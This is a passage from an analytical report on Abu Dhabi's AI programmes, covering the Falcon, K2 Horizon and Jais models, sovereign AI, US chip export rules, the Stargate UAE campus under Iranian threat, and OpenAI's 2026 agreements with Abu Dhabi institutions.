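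Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83%, higher than all the open Arabic and multilingual models in TII's comparison. The general Falcon-H1 Arabic model of the same size had scored 82.18% in January, about 31 fewer correct answers. The extra training therefore brought only a small gain on this test, and some of it could be chance. The test is also multiple-choice, so it measures whether a model can pick the right meaning, which is easier than writing natural Emirati.

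Some of the rival models' scores in the January results look unreliable. The basic version of Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model, scored 57.29%, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 26%, about the same as guessing. Instruction training would not normally destroy so much knowledge. More likely, the scoring method did not suit the way that version answers questions.

### K2

MBZUAI launched IFM in May 2025, and it now has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its K2 models are unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The series began with an original K2 model, followed by the reasoning model K2-Think, the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 and, in January 2026, K2 Think V2 (Middle East AI News, *MBZUAI’s IFM releases world’s largest*). IFM built K2-V2 from scratch. In *K2-V2*, its K2 Team (2025) called the model the strongest fully open one and reported that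 it outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size.

The difference between open-weight and fully open models is central to IFM's work. Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, but they cannot see what data its makers trained it on. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so researchers can, for example, check whether the data contained test questions, or repeat part of the training with a change. Very few developers release this much. Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president and IFM's founder, argues that progress in AI depends on people being able to examine and improve the technology rather than just pay for access to it.

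On 3 September 2026 IFM released K2 Horizon, a set of six models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use:

- 0.9 billion parameters, for devices such as watches and glasses
- 3.7 billion and 7 billion, for phones
- 32 billion, for laptops and local servers
- 36 billion, of which 4 billion are active at a time, also for local servers
- 375 billion, of which 23 billion are active at a time, for large organisations

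The two models with "active" parameters use only part of the network for each piece of text, so they need less computing power than their full size suggests. IFM also developed a way to generate blocks of text in parallel, which it says makes the models about three times faster without lowering quality.

MBZUAI announced that every K2 Horizon model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology, but the release was less complete. At launch, the largest model was open-weight rather than fully open. IFM wrote in its description, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that it had released the final version of the model and that the data, training code and intermediate versions "will be released". The page also has headings for the code and data, so IFM may have added some of them later. The 32-billion-parameter model first appeared in an unfinished version, with the final one still to come,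 according to IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*.

### How the models compare with the leaders

MBZUAI says that its three smallest K2 Horizon models are the best of their size. IFM published a detailed comparison of the largest with other models, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis where it could and its own tests elsewhere. The largest model scored higher than MiniMax-M3, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, on 10 of 18 tests. It scored lower than GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model with twice as many parameters, on 14 of the 17 tests with scores for both.

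K2 Horizon does best on tests of agentic work. On Toolathlon, which tests whether a model can use software tools, it scored 65.3% against 59.9% for GLM 5.2. It is much weaker at difficult science. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 8.6% against 20.9% for GLM 5.2.

Independent testing also places K2 Horizon well above average but behind the leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gave the largest model 31 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, against a median of 18 for large open-weight models. That is a good result for an institute less than two years old, but the median is a low standard. The best open-weight models of late 2026 come from Chinese companies and are considerably stronger. Few companies seem to have adopted the largest model so far. MBZUAI had named four partners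 for the K2 Horizon series, but Artificial Analysis found only one company offering online access to the largest model.

The index is not much use for judging TII's recent models. Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2の知能、性能、料金の分析* lists the index's nine current tests, which cover areas such as office work, programming, factual knowledge and science. None tests Arabic. A small model that understands Emirati proverbs could be the better choice for a government helpline in Abu Dhabi, even though it would score badly on the index. No Falcon model has regained the position in general ability that Falcon 180B held in 2023, and TII no longer seems to be trying to regain it.

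### Why does one emirate fund two model families?

Abu Dhabi probably has two language-model programmes because it founded a university, MBZUAI, in 2019 and a research council, ATRC, in 2020, and each went on to build models. TII released its large Falcon models before the AIATC existed, so the AIATC inherited at least one of the two programmes. It has published no plan that divides the work between them.

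The two families have nevertheless become more specialised. TII now makes small models for particular tasks, many of them in Arabic, and ATRC has an arm that can build companies around them. IFM makes general-purpose models at many sizes and tries to publish everything needed to reproduce them. Publishing this much fits MBZUAI's legal purpose of creating knowledge and helps the university train researchers, because they can study the whole process of building a model. Having two teams also lets Abu Dhabi try different technical designs. If TII's combination of Mamba and transformers proves a dead end, IFM's models will not be affected.

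The argument that effort is duplicated is strongest for Arabic, because Abu Dhabi has a third model family there, Jais. MBZUAI and Inception, a subsidiary of G42, released the first Jais model in 2023. On 24 October 2026, less than three weeks after TII introduced Falcon-Emirati and Falcon-ASR, MBZUAI and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42 presented Jais 3, which Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, described as a tool for mastering Arabic dialects. The Jais platform can transcribe formal Arabic and dialects from 19 Arab countries, so it competes directly with part of Falcon-ASR's work. The competition is serious, because in TII's own Alyah study, Alkaabi and colleagues wrote that Jais-2-70B was the best of the large models, although their table of results left it out.

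The general models overlap as well. Falcon-H1 and K2 Horizon both include a model with 7 billion parameters and another with just over 30 billion. Each team has to collect and clean data, hire scarce specialists and pay for computing time, and Abu Dhabi's government funds both institutions. Neither publishes the cost of its models, so outsiders cannot tell how much a merger would save. The savings could be small if most of the money goes on training runs that the two teams would want to do anyway.

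The two teams appear to divide the work on general-purpose models, but much less clearly on Arabic ones. Some competition in Arabic may be useful, since dialects differ widely and few developers elsewhere give them much attention. But the teams could share recordings, dialect data and tests while building separate models, and there is no public sign that they do.

The AIATC has said little that clarifies its connection to ATRC, the Falcon models and MBZUAI. Its members discussed how to support open-source models at their October 2026 meeting, but the official report mentioned no decision on funding or on which institution should do what. The report also did not define "open-source", so the council's support could cover any model that people can download or only those released with their data and code.

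TII's next models may show more clearly whether TII and IFM are coordinating their work. Under a planned division of labour, IFM would build the general models and TII would adapt them for Emirati users, which IFM's licence already allows. TII based Falcon-Emirati on its own earlier model, but IFM's K2 Horizon had come out only five weeks before, too late for TII to realistically use it. If TII keeps training its own general models now that K2 Horizon is available, the two programmes are probably still running independently.

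## What does the UAE offer as sovereign AI, and who controls it?

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to run AI on models, data and computers that it controls. The term does not specify how much control is enough, and Emirati officials do not seem to have published a definition that does. Their statements about the country's AI ambitions vary.

When the UAE and the United States announced a joint AI campus in May 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon spoke as chairman of the AIATC and praised "fostering global collaboration in artificial intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In July 2026 Al Olama told the United Nations that access to technology and infrastructure must come first, as Combs (2026) reported in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*. That October, Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, described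 AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. In the same month Sheikh Tahnoon told the AIATC that Abu Dhabi aims to help develop AI as well as adopt it, which was the only one of these four statements about developing AI in the UAE.

### Control at home and services for other states

These statements mix two offers. One is AI that the UAE controls for itself. The other is computing, models or services that Emirati institutions supply to other states, which might use them to gain some control over their own AI.

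A government can have access to AI without controlling it. The US Department of Commerce announced that the new campus in Abu Dhabi would reserve its computing power for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. If Ethiopia's government rented computing power there, it would probably sign a contract with an American company to use American chips on Emirati soil. It would get faster computers than it has at home, but either the US or the UAE government could interrupt the service.

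If Ethiopia instead downloaded a K2 model, it could run the model on its own computers whatever Abu Dhabi later decided. The free product therefore gives a foreign state more control than the paid one, although K2 is weaker than the leading commercial models.

The export business is still mostly an ambition. Xiao said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people, but EconoTimes found no named overseas customers or revenue forecast. His figure is close to one in the May 2025 announcement, which put nearly half the world's population within 3,200 km of the UAE. His figure probably counts everyone close enough for a fast connection, whether or not their governments want the service.

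### Who controls each part?

The table divides the UAE's AI supply into parts. Most of the contracts are private, so some entries are inferred from who builds, sells or runs each part.

| Part | Who owns or employs it | Who could cut it off | Whose law matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | G42, government agencies or US companies, depending on the site | The US government, by stopping new deliveries | US export law |
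| Data centres | G42 leads the largest project | Emirati authorities, or US partners that withdraw | Emirati law for the site, US law for much of the equipment |
| OpenAI's models | OpenAI | OpenAI or the US government | US law and the contracts |
| Falcon and K2 | TII and MBZUAI | Nobody, once a user has a copy | Abu Dhabi law for the makers, licence terms for users |
| Data | Usually the Emirati body that collects it | That body, or a company that processes the data | Emirati law, and US law where a US company holds the data |
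| Capital | Abu Dhabi's funds and companies | Abu Dhabi, or the US for investments there | Emirati law at home, US law for US assets |
| Staff | Universities, institutes and companies | The staff themselves, their employers and sometimes their home governments | Emirati labour law, and US export law for some work by Americans |

Data stored in the UAE may still be subject to American law. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, lets US authorities with a valid legal order demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Whether they could obtain an Emirati agency's records this way would depend on what the provider keeps and who holds the encryption keys.

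The UAE is strongest in capital. Its direct investment in the United States is worth more than $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). MGX, the investment company that the AIATC announced in March 2024, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. This wealth gives Abu Dhabi bargaining power, but a minority stake in an AI company does not normally let the investor decide who may use the company's models. Investments in America are also subject to American jurisdiction.

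US export law can restrict what people do as well as what goods are shipped. Until July 2026, it restricted what Americans could do to support missile-related work in the UAE. It can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, so an Emirati institute that hires American engineers may need to check what those engineers are allowed to share.

### The US conditions on chips

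The UAE's plans depend on chips designed by the US company Nvidia. To get them, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department eased its export controls on the UAE, adding it to a group of close US allies that can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. The UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export-control regimes, as Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

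The rule treats advanced AI chips more strictly than most other goods. Exporters still need a licence to send them to the UAE unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The government's approval does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or grantees. The Commerce Department has promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, but MGX's chips still need licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

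The rule is less clear about TII, which makes Falcon, and MBZUAI, which makes K2. Both are public bodies of Abu Dhabi, but the rule does not specify whether "government agencies of the UAE" include an emirate's research institute or university. If the Commerce Department regards them as grantees, they will need licences for their own advanced chips or will have to use an approved company's computers.

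G42 and Core42 face a more serious condition. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase, so it could refer to where a company is registered, where its headquarters are or who owns it. Five days after the rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A small sale would leave control in Abu Dhabi and might not meet the condition.

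G42, the company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans, faces an awkward choice. It can try to become American, or it can remain Emirati and ask the US government for permission. An expiry would not switch off the chips G42 already has, but would make them harder to replace or add to.

The Commerce Department can also change the terms quickly. It introduced the July rule without advance notice or public comment, and US law would probably let it tighten the rule the same way. It finalised a further AI export rule in November 2026, according to *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026).

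### The UAE–US AI campus

The campus, the largest test of these arrangements, was originally planned as a 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, running on nuclear, solar and gas power. At full capacity, it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

G42 is building the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. Oracle would profit if they used it, so his claim is partly promotional.

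Progress seems slow for a plan of this size. In June 2026 TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would start operating before the end of the year. On 26 October G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026, but gave no date and had not yet confirmed any working capacity. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus.

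The AIATC reviewed the campus at its October 2026 meeting, but it is unclear whether the council can approve or reject changes to the project. G42 and its American partners would have to carry out any changes, and two of G42's leaders, Sheikh Tahnoon and Xiao, sit on the council.

### The effect of the war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 showed that data centres in the UAE are at risk of attack, which export licences cannot prevent. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a possible target and claimed to show its location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

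By September the UAE was revising its plans, six people told Reuters. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the rest of the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground sites, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including military data. Sources also described missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion, or what it would cost.

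G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. The two accounts are compatible if G42 meant the first phase. Daniel Benaim, a former US official now at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called changes to protect infrastructure "vitally necessary". He expected every country in the region to look for ways to reassure investors.

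A dispersed network would also change the politics of the project, because the UAE's mountains run partly through Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, where Abu Dhabi's government has no authority of its own. Data centres there would need agreements with those emirates or a larger federal role.

The American partnership has made the UAE's access to chips more secure, but it has also made the country's data centres more attractive targets. Owning more of the technology would not make those data centres less vulnerable to missiles.

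### The OpenAI agreements and home-made models

On 2 November 2026 Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed watched OpenAI sign four agreements with Abu Dhabi institutions and companies. Al Bayan described them in detail:

- ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, will use OpenAI's GPT models across its operations, through a partnership that includes Inception42, a subsidiary of G42.
- Abu Dhabi's government will convert a set of its policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read.
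- Mubadala will work with OpenAI and Inception42 on AI that analyses investments and looks for opportunities and risks.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years promoting AI in government, business and education across the UAE.

The government project is already running in a pilot for food imports at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority. AI systems help officials check whether applications meet the rules, and officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. The officials remain responsible for final decisions. DGE leads the project, and the computing takes place in the UAE through OpenAI's local inference service, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. (Inference means running a model after its training.)

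The models run in the UAE, but OpenAI still owns them. Al Bayan's report does not call the arrangement sovereign AI or mention Falcon, K2 or Jais. For demanding general work, Abu Dhabi evidently prefers a leading foreign model to its own weaker or more specialised ones.

Inception42 helped present the Arabic model Jais 3 nine days before the signing, and it now also has a five-year agreement to help sell OpenAI's models to Emirati institutions. It could combine the two, for example by using Jais to transcribe a caller's dialect and GPT to answer the question. But where one model can do the whole job, Inception42 may find OpenAI's easier to sell.

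The domestic models could still serve as a backup. If OpenAI withdrew its service, the machine-readable regulations would remain useful as long as DGE keeps them in a format other models can read. A K2 model might then take over the simpler checks. The announced terms do not require anyone to test such a replacement, and an untested backup could fail when officials need it.

### Is partial control enough?

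The UAE is only partly sovereign in AI because it relies on American chips and models. The US government can restrict the chips, OpenAI controls its own models, and US companies will operate much of the campus. Abu Dhabi controls its money, land, power supply and public data, and the models that its institutes make. It could keep basic AI services running without American help, but could not easily keep up with the leading models.

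Emirati companies answer that closer ties with the United States make the country safer. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued that the July rule would strengthen AI security and rejected some commentary on it as "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The argument has some force, because few countries can make advanced chips and a reliable supplier may be worth more than a weak domestic industry. But the April 2027 deadline means Core42's own supply is not yet secure.

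Some American critics think the UAE got too much. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy argued that the US had significantly relaxed its export controls and that it was unclear what it got in return. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by saying that the UAE had supported American forces in the war with Iran, promised to prevent the diversion of technology and reaffirmed a commitment to matching investments in US AI infrastructure. The announcement gives no figure for those investments, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange was fair.

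### Sheikh Tahnoon's overlapping roles

Sheikh Tahnoon's overlapping roles raise a separate problem of control within the UAE. He chairs the AIATC, which helps set Abu Dhabi's AI policy; G42, which supplies AI; and MGX, which invests in it. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, so he advises on the security risks.

Each of the November agreements involved an organisation led by an AIATC member, or that organisation's subsidiary. MGX is also an investor in OpenAI, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Abu Dhabi's institutions could therefore profit as investors from contracts they sign as customers. They may still have chosen OpenAI on merit, since its models are among the best available. But the AIATC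 has published no rules on conflicts of interest, so rival suppliers have little reason to trust the process.

The same overlap has caused a dispute in Washington. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family. MGX had also used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. Warren called the July export rule "corrupt" and demanded that officials testify. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced the decision. That leaves her suspicion unproven, though an official rule is unlikely to contain such evidence.

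There is also a practical case for combining the roles. One person can bring together the capital, companies and security guarantees that a project like the campus needs, and American negotiators know whom to call. The arrangement helps the UAE move quickly, but it leaves few people able to stop a bad project.

Al Olama has argued for both speed and accountability in AI. In October 2026 he told CNBC that the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to halt their progress. According to Al Bayan, he described the country's position as "cautious optimism" and thought the global debate had become far too pessimistic. He also objected to AI companies calling themselves "labs", because the word suggests non-profit bodies working for the public good. He argued that they are businesses and that governments should hold them accountable. Six days later, *Omar Al Olama* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported his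 view that AI must earn trust through risk-based oversight before it gains broader powers.

That principle would be hard to apply to G42, because the announced powers of Al Olama's Authority allow it to enforce standards only on federal entities. Any official who wanted to hold G42 accountable would also have to challenge the national security adviser.
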